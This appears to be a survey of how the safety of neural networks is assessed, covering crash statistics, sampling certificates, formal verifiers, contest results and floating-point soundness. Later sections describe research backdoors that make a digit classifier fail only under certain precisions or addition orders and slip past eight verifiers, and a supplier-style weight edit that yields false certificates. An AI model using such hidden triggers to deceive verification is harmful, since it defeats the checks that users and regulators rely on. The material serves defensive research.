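Crashes are common enough to measure. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule, showing that a car does at least as well would take 1.6 million miles without a crash or 3.9 million without an injury. The distance needed is longer if the car does crash, but a large fleet can still cover it. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had passed 20 million. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has since compared Waymo's record with that of human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless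 cars crash less often than people*.

That comparison required considerable adjustment because driverless-car companies must report crashes under different rules from those for human drivers. It was possible only because Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Other companies do not, so IIHS concludes that nobody can know how often their cars crash. A low crash rate also does not establish a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still mishandle the rare situations that kill people.

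Companies also update their fleets' software as the miles accumulate. If an assessor is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, the old version's miles count in full. If the assessor is only 99% sure, Zhao and colleagues find that the 69 million miles in their example are no longer enough, and the new version must drive about 19 million more without a death. Deaths also increase the required mileage. After 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, whereas the RAND method requires about 5 billion.

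### A proposed certificate for black boxes

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed that regulators certify AI systems by sampling, without looking inside them. A public authority would set a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system's failure probability stays below δ.

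To test, for example, a network that detects pedestrians for an automatic braking system, RoMA starts from one image, makes many slightly disturbed copies, and records the network's highest score for any wrong label on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian images, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

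Levy and Perl use braking as their case study, with δ set at 10^-9 per hour, but they describe the procedure without running it on a real system, so there is no measured bound. They point out that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. It turns out to be enormous. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, the number of images needed is

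n = ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18.

At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. If we instead counted failures and found none, we would need 4.6 billion images for the same confidence, which would take 77 minutes at that speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images here because it allows for results that vary widely, which makes the sample grow with the square of the precision.

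RoMA's reliance on the normal curve is an even weaker point. The curve lets RoMA estimate failures much rarer than any in its sample, but an event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples rarely reach beyond three or four. Testing those samples for normality therefore cannot show that the curve still holds at six. In validation on small networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities, but this is not evidence about rates near 10^-9.

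The braking example also mixes units, because its limit is per hour while RoMA measures failures per disturbed image. Levy and Perl rightly weight each kind of disturbance by how often it occurs, but they do not work out how many images the system processes in an hour. At ten images a second, a limit of 10^-9 per hour becomes about 2.8 × 10^-14 per image. And because gRoMA samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, it would not count a pedestrian the network misses in perfect conditions. The certificate would usefully show that correct classifications are stable, but a regulator would need separate evidence of the network's accuracy.

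### How reliable are AI agents?

The usual measurements for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, are nowhere near these levels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports "time horizons", which measure the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. A longer horizon means that a model can do harder work, but it still fails one in five tasks at its 80% horizon, while the loosest SIL grade allows at most one failure in ten demands.

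However, a failed task is usually not a dangerous one. An agent that gives up on a programming problem has failed harmlessly, while one that deletes a customer's database in the course of solving it may count as a success. To calculate the rate of dangerous failures per hour, an engineer needs the number of tasks per hour and the chance that a task, completed or not, leads to harm. Suppose an agent does ten tasks an hour and one task in 50,000 causes harm. The rate is then 2 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour. To show that harm is at least that rare, testers would have to check 150,000 tasks for harm and find none.

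An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent might have an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so it would complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time. Another might always complete the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest. The second agent's failures are systematic, so an operator who knows which tasks it fails can avoid assigning them. Repeating one task a thousand times would reveal the difference, but the resulting 3/n limit would apply only to that task.

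Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A test that uses only one wording of each request would miss these switches.

### Inputs that the test did not sample

The 3/n limit assumes that inputs appear in the test in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a driving system passes 3 million test images without an error, which gives a limit of one in a million, but it always fails on one rare kind of road sign. If the sign appears in an average of one in 10 million test images, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3 million includes it. If the cars then move to a city where the sign appears in one image in a thousand, the true failure rate is a thousand times the limit.

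A tester can allow for this only by knowing how different the two settings are. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the limit becomes 3w/n. In the example w is 10,000, so the limit rises to one in a hundred, which is correct but too high to be of much use. Often nobody knows w. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there was no way to measure how demanding a program's environment is, so testers could not carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Simulation has the same problem. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, which would be more than enough to support a claim about the rate of deaths if simulated traffic matched real traffic in every respect that matters.

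The calculation fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. If one in a billion produces a dangerous answer, a random test will rarely find one, yet about 10^41 such prompts exist. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, and the failure rate under attack is then close to 1. Levy and Perl accept this limit and exclude malicious attacks from their certificate.

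Even without an attacker, a systematic search can find failures that sampling misses, as Bak and Tran's search did for the collision adviser. A proof that covers every input in a set holds for those inputs regardless of how often they occur or who chooses them.

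## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A verifier takes a trained network N, a set X of inputs and a property P, and tries to establish that

for every x in X, the output N(x) satisfies P.

If the verifier succeeds, no input in X can break the property P. If it finds an input that does, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown". X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For property 3 of the collision adviser, the box contains distances, angles and speeds. For an image classifier, it might contain every image whose colour values differ from those of one photo by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255, and P might be that the label stays the same.

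### Bounding the output

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from limits on the inputs and computes limits on each layer's values in turn, through to the output. The difficulty is keeping these limits tight.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose we want a verifier to prove that. The simplest kind of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the first node's output lies between 0 and 1. The second node's output does too, so interval arithmetic concludes that y is at most 2. This limit is valid but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x1 would have to exceed x2 by 1 while x2 exceeded x1 by 1. Interval arithmetic can't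 rule out this impossible case because it doesn't track that both nodes depend on the same inputs.

A tighter method keeps that information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to zero and then rises to 1. A line drawn from its left end to its right end never falls below it, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u,

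ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This line forms a triangle with the two lower limits ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, which is why the method is known as the triangle relaxation. For the toy network it gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the limit is exactly right.

Verifiers can also adjust the lower line. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so every such α gives a valid limit, but some give tighter limits than others. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 has a minimum of 0 for z between −1 and 1. The lower limit is −1/2 with α = 0 or α = 1, and exactly 0 with α = 1/2. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights.

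Other verifiers propagate shapes called zonotopes. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as a central point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. If two values share a factor, the zonotope preserves the connection between them, and the limit for the toy network is again 1.

### Splitting into cases

The triangle relaxation is not always enough. Replace the second node of the toy network, so that

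y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The true maximum is still 1, but the relaxation gives only y ≤ x1 + 1/2, a bound that can be as high as 1.5. A verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one with a node off and one with it on, because in each case the node's output is exactly linear and needs no relaxation.

If the second node is off, it contributes 0 and the first contributes at most 1, so the claim holds. If the second node is on, it contributes exactly x1 + x2 − 1, but relaxing the first node still allows 1.5, so the verifier splits this case by whether the first node is on or off. With both nodes on, y = 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. With only the second on, y = x1 + x2 − 1, which is also at most 1, so the claim holds in all three cases.

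This procedure is called branch and bound. Two nodes allow four combinations of off and on, but the verifier needed only three cases because it did not have to split the case in which the second node was off. Nodes whose input has the same sign throughout X need no split. Each undecided node that remains can double the number of cases, so k of them can require up to 2^k cases.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, each of which can be active or inactive, which would allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. In practice verifiers need to check far fewer. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports tests of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, on the standard ACAS Xu problems. CORA proved 138, found counterexamples for 47, and left one unsolved. Without the paper's new refinement, it needed an average of about 1,600 cases per problem and at most 133,438. The average time was 0.7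 seconds, whereas some of these problems took days in 2017.

No such improvement can be guaranteed for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

One set of problems in the 2026 contest shows where the difficulty comes from. As Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem encodes a logical formula as a ReLU network, so that the formula has a solution exactly when the network has a counterexample. The formulas are lists of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). The node ReLU(1 − a − b − c) can encode this clause, since it outputs 1 if all three variables are 0 and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs can take any value between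 0 and 1, so the network must also check that each variable is a whole number. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) does this, since it is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve every such formula quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks engineers want to verify may be much easier. It still means that success in verifying today's networks is poor evidence that larger ones can be verified, because a modest increase in undecided nodes can make a problem infeasible to solve.

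### What the contest results cover

Each problem in the yearly contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit, such as 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. All the verifiers run on rented machines that cost the same. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems on 467 networks.

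α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Close behind, with 3,108, was Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write this verifier over two months.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives an idea of how much case splitting matters. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without splitting cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of the difference must come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but finding a failure still seems much easier than proving that there is none.

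The networks differ enormously in size, as this selection of benchmarks shows.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | The controller moves a simulated drone toward its target |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | A controlled system never leaves a set of safe states |
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
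| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | Turn advice obeys a rule such as property 3 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | Small changes to a photo do not change its label |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | Changes to chosen pixels of a photo do not change its label |

The number of undecided nodes, which grows with the size of the box, is a better guide to the difficulty of verifying a network than the number of parameters. The contest includes VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 that is about ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but verifiers cannot necessarily handle every network of that size. The properties to be checked for VGG16 allow anywhere from one pixel to all of them to change. If only one pixel can change, most nodes probably keep the same sign throughout the box and need no splitting. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million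 parameters but only two inputs.

For the same reason, we can infer little from the 94% about any particular kind of network. Almost a third of all problems come from the sentence filter and about one in 200 from VGG16. The 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve could include every problem on vision transformers without changing its total.

The choice of problems within a benchmark also affects the result. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could prove safe, so the remaining images are harder than a random sample. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses networks that a program has rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided nodes. A benchmark drawn from certifiably trained classifiers contains 60 problems, including 18 (30%) that α,β-CROWN had already failed to finish within 1,000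 seconds. It failed to finish only 5% of the problems in the test sets they came from.

Other choices have the opposite effect. Participants can vote down benchmarks that their tools do not support, and a few benchmarks have been in use for years, so developers know them well. The solved share is therefore a fair way to compare verifiers, but it isn't an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network that a company wants to certify.

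It is also not a good measure of progress over time, because participants vote on the benchmarks again for each contest. The regular track of the 2025 contest had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 organisers' ideas for the future include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

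### Training a network to be provable

The usual property to prove about an image classifier is local robustness, which means that every image within a stated distance of a test image gets the same label as the test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks, all trained to be robust. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

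| Images and distance | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

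CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. TinyImageNet has slightly larger photos in 200 classes. A person would hardly notice a change of 2/255.

The networks do even this well only because of certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. Certified training instead runs bound propagation at each step to find the worst scores that any image in the box around a training image might produce, then adjusts the weights to improve those scores. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a monograph on these methods, covers using the same bounds both to check a finished network and to guide its training.

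Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 57% for the networks trained for a distance of 8/255. Part of the loss is probably unavoidable, since a network that must ignore small differences can't use them to tell a cat from a dog. The rest comes partly from loose bounds. For the toy network, interval arithmetic allowed an output of 2, which no input can produce. Training against such bounds reduces accuracy to eliminate errors that could never happen. The method used for these six networks, MTL-IBP, reduces this problem by combining the interval bounds with actual attacks on each image.

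Training for a larger distance also seems to make verification easier, probably because it leaves fewer nodes undecided. The verifier timed out on about 1.3% of the images at 8/255. At 2/255, it timed out on 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for the wide one.

These timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. If all the properties that timed out turned out to be true, certified accuracy at 2/255 would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Giving the verifier more time could settle this, but the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks already took about 35 days of computing.

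A certified accuracy of 66% rests on 6,604 proofs, each valid only for one small box around one test image, and the percentage itself is a measurement that describes only this test set. A new photo will almost certainly lie outside all of those boxes. A company could run the verifier on each new photo as it arrives, if it had enough time. But nobody would know the right label for the photo, so the verifier could prove only that small changes to the photo would not alter the network's answer, not that the answer is correct.

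### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds the products. The sum determines how much the first token draws on the second.

Bound propagation works less well for attention than for a ReLU network because attention multiplies two values that both vary with the input. In a ReLU network, each node multiplies varying values by fixed weights, so everything except the ReLU is linear. In attention, suppose a query and a key both equal x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their product, x², lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. The layer then applies an exponential function and a division to the scores,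 which loosens the bounds further.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) gives linear bounds on these products, with parameters that a verifier can adjust much as it adjusts α for a ReLU. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls transformers extremely difficult to verify because of computations like these. The contest supports that assessment. Its two vision transformers have only two and three layers, and their makers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The two networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly.

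Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard programs for bound propagation must fit all their matrices onto a single graphics processor. They adapt techniques that AI companies use to spread the training of a large model over many processors. That should allow bounds on larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds, and it can't offset the doubling of the number of cases with each undecided node.

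The most ambitious attempt so far to prove something about a language model is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They studied the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Zhang and colleagues let every number in a prompt's embeddings vary by up to ε and asked whether the model's prediction of the next token could change. As far as they know, nobody had previously reported verifying a model of this size from end to end.

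The certificates allow only very small changes. By their own calibration, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 reaches only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token. No user can type a change that small, because the smallest edit replaces a whole token. The certificates therefore cover no actual rewording of the prompt, and each applies to only one token of the answer.

The certificates for the full GPT-2 model are also not formal guarantees in the strict sense, because they rely on an estimated error bound. To avoid accumulating loose bounds over many layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the layers with a linear approximation near the prompt and add a margin for its error. They have a formula that provably bounds this error, but on a small test model it gave a margin at least 75 times as wide as the errors they estimated by sampling. For GPT-2 they therefore double the sampled estimate and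 use that as the margin. They describe the results as sound, and an extensive search for counterexamples found none in 450 tests. But sampling can miss the largest error, which could be more than twice the estimate.

Their results for GPT-2's first attention layer do not need the sampled margin. An attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and they studied two that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words. They asked whether the token a head attends to most could change. At ε = 0.0005, their proofs ruled out a change on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. Earlier research had described the two heads in the same way, so a proof of this kind can reveal a difference that researchers miss when they look at one prompt at a time.

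In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use more realistic changes, replacing words with synonyms. With five synonyms for each word, a 20-word sentence has about 4 × 10^15 versions, too many to check separately. They therefore draw a convex shape around the embeddings of each word's synonyms and verify all the points inside it.

Ladner and Althoff verify the tools that researchers use to interpret a model, rather than the model's answer. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, re-expresses the activity inside a layer as a short list of features that people can label, such as "growing a pathogen". They prove limits on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from the real activity. Because existing verifiers can't carry the bounds through all of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff compute new bounds at each layer, starting from a set built from the activity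 that sampled rewordings of the input produce there. The guarantee for a layer holds only if that set contains everything the earlier layers can pass to it.

Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder to make it easier to verify. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced the original words. GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of the sentences in which they replaced just one word with a synonym. No verifier, however good, could prove that synonyms leave the prediction unchanged for those sentences, because it is false.

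Researchers are developing other methods for such models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, works toward a kind of set suited to propagating bounds through large GPT models. It is by Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind the verifier NeuralSAT. GPT-2 is roughly the largest model anyone has tried to verify so far, and the models companies deploy are vastly larger.

The sentence filter in the contest avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for the benchmark, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. One version recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generate rewordings and take the smallest box that contains the lists for all the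 rewordings. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class.

Such a proof is feasible because the small network has only 4,000 parameters. But the guarantee depends on where the unverified language model places each sentence. If the model places a user's wording of the question outside the box, the guarantee does not apply, and the proof does not establish how often that will happen.

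### From robustness to safety

Local robustness is popular partly because it is easy to specify. The label of a test photo serves as the specification, so nobody has to define what a cat looks like. Without such a definition, however, robustness is a poor substitute for safety. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust to changes of any size. A network may also robustly mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, and a proof would then show that small changes to the image do not correct the mistake.

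Researchers also choose the distances to suit what verifiers can handle. A benchmark for indoor robots uses a realistic disturbance, a slight movement or turn of the camera, rather than arbitrary changes to pixels. But the movements it covers are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than any robot's camera would shake.

It is still reasonable to require local robustness, especially where someone might tamper with the input, because a classifier whose answer changes with invisible noise can't be trusted in a car. But robustness is one requirement among many, and proving it doesn't show that the classifier meets the others.

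Collision rules such as property 3 are closer to safety because their inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can explain what a distance of 1,500 feet and a head-on course mean, and why "clear of conflict" would be dangerous there. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a similar benchmark to the contest, with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the benchmark's properties concern robustness. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings change, or to lie in an expected range for certain readings.

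These rules all concern one output at a time, but the near collisions that Bak and Tran found developed over whole encounters. Stability proofs cover how a system moves over time. They use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its target and is zero only there. For example, if a controller halves a drone's height error every second and V is the size of that error, V keeps falling and the drone approaches the right height. For a neural controller, a verifier tries to prove that V falls from every state in a region. If it succeeds, and all states with V below some limit c lie inside that region, then a drone that starts with V below c will stay below c.

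The quadrotor benchmark poses this problem for rings of states, with V between two values in each ring. Each proof covers one ring, so a guarantee for the whole region requires proofs for rings that cover it without gaps. The safety certificates in the contest use a related idea, in which a second network marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs, which is a far stronger guarantee than a claim about one output.

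These are the most valuable properties that anyone verifies about neural networks, but the networks involved are also the smallest. The proofs also depend on a model of how the system moves. In the quadrotor benchmark, that model is itself a small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of a drone that moves in two dimensions, so the proof applies to the imitation. To extend it to a real drone, an engineer would need a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the drone, and enough margin in the proof to absorb that difference.

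The task is harder still when the input comes from a camera, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an aircraft two metres left of a taxiway's centre line. One benchmark works around this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It adds a second network, trained to generate such images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier treats the two networks as one with four inputs, so it can check the steering for every position and heading in a range. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce but no others, so it does not cover a snowy taxiway if the generator cannot produce images of one.

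## Does the proof hold for the software and chips that run the network?

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function of real numbers, with exact arithmetic. A chip stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so the running program computes a slightly different function.

Most networks run in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2^53 but only for even numbers just above that. The computer therefore rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, which means that

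(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

In the 32-bit format, which is more common for neural networks, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

One node of a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides that work among many parallel units. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the program processes together). On some systems, the order also varies from run to run.

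The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost the same score. The rest of the answer may then come out differently, even if the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A company that serves a language model typically groups requests from different users into batches, whose size changes with traffic, and the order of addition can change with the batch size. Engineers can write code that adds in the same order for every batch size, but it usually runs more slowly. Fixing the order makes the answers repeatable, though not more accurate, and leaves a verifier with only one order of addition to consider.

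### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the running program can produce. They note that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a similar problem and calls it the "implementation gap".

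A proof that holds for a real-number network can fail for the program that runs it, as one constructed example shows. A node adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The exact total is 512, and adding from left to right gives 512. But if the program starts with 2^24 and then adds the ones, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the total is 0. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and adds from left to right concludes that the output is exactly 512, which is correct for the real-number network but wrong for a program that starts with 2^24.

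Szász and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding always gives an interval that contains the exact value. The interval's lower limit is also valid for the running program if the verifier adds in the order that produces the program's lowest output, and its upper limit is valid if the verifier adds in the order that produces the highest. But if the program may add in any order, then for some inputs and some verifier order, the interval misses a possible output. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not reliably find the lowest output. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as verifying a ReLU network. They also prove that verifiers based on zonotopes have the same weakness.

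They then exploited this weakness by hiding nodes like the one above in a network that reads handwritten digits. These backdoors made the network give wrong labels when the computer used a particular precision or order of addition. The network normally labelled 98.11% of test images correctly, but with a backdoor active it labelled only 0.11% correctly. One backdoor was active on a graphics processor when the program handled one image at a time, and inactive when it handled ten. With a different software library on an ordinary processor, the same backdoor was active for ten images and inactive for one. A company could test such a network thoroughly in batches of ten and then deploy it in a setting where it mislabels almost every image.

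Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten set-ups. None of the ten detected the backdoor that depended on precision or the hardest of the three that depended on order. All ten detected the easiest of those three, and four detected the one in between.

These results show that the verifiers do not cover deployment, but they don't show that ordinary networks misbehave, because someone had to choose the weights to deceive a verifier. The hardest backdoor was not active in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, and a company could reduce the risk from the precision backdoor by verifying at the precision it deploys. The attack is more worrying for a company that gets its network from a supplier it can't fully trust, since a proof would be the natural way to check such a network.

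Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they think building one would require strong assumptions about the deployed system. Ideally, the system would always add numbers in one known order, which the verifier could then follow exactly.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

One way to avoid the problem is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1024. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error is never more than a known fraction of the step. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification. But the format covers only a narrow range of numbers, and converting a trained network to fixed point changes its outputs, so the proof must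 be about the converted network.

Floating-point networks need an allowance for rounding. A textbook result limits the error in a sum of n numbers, whatever the order of addition:

error ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2^-24 for 32-bit numbers rounded to the nearest value. The node with 512 ones adds 514 numbers whose absolute values total about 2^25, so the error is at most about 1,026. A verifier that allows for this concludes that the output lies between about −514 and 1,538, a range that includes the troublesome 0. A valid limit is therefore cheap to compute, even if the tightest one is hard to find. It is wide here only because the node adds and subtracts a huge number. For a more ordinary node that adds 1,000 products with absolute values totalling 100, the limit on the error is about 0.006.

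*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) develops an allowance of this kind for whole networks. It builds on a fast way to prove local robustness that uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how quickly the gap between the winning score and another score can change as the input changes. If the gap is 3 for some image and L is 5, the gap shrinks by at most 2.5 within a distance of 0.5, so the label cannot change there. Earlier researchers had written a program for this check, proved the program correct and made it calculate in exact fractions. Murray still found false certificates, because the network itself runs in floating point.

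For ordinary networks, the false certificates involved tiny distances, from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 at 32 bits and up to 9 × 10^-3 at 16 bits. The largest 16-bit distance is more than the smallest possible change to one pixel in a normal image file (about 4 × 10^-3). Murray also searched around the certified test images at 32 bits, using the distances researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, and found no false certificates.

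Murray then altered a digit network as a hostile supplier might, by adding a million to every node in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within that distance that the network labelled differently. The same change to a network for CIFAR-10 photos produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

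Murray's remedy is to certify an input only if

gap > L · ε + rounding allowance,

where ε is the distance and the allowance covers rounding at every input within it. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also rejected few others, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss.

This is the most practical answer so far, but it has been shown to work only on simple, fully connected networks. It assumes that the chip rounds each operation according to the usual standard, IEEE 754. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has proved correct.

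A more ambitious approach is to verify the program text itself. This might be necessary because code can behave differently from the formula it implements. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x very slightly above 15. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would therefore not hold for the running code.

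Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program, often because they had tried every possible input or built the program to have that answer. On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one in five answers was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one network layer.

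Most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier set of such programs. A larger set in late 2025 had a more moderate effect. For now, verifying the code itself is realistic for individual functions but not for whole networks.

### How often are the verifiers wrong?

Bugs in the verifiers are a separate problem from rounding. The 2026 contest results from Ladner and colleagues show where the eight entrants with wrong or unsupported results erred.

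| Verifier | Place | Faulty results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 | 661 on the sentence filter, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | 86 on the sentence filter, 8 on problems with hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 | 54 on the sentence filter, 4 on other benchmarks |
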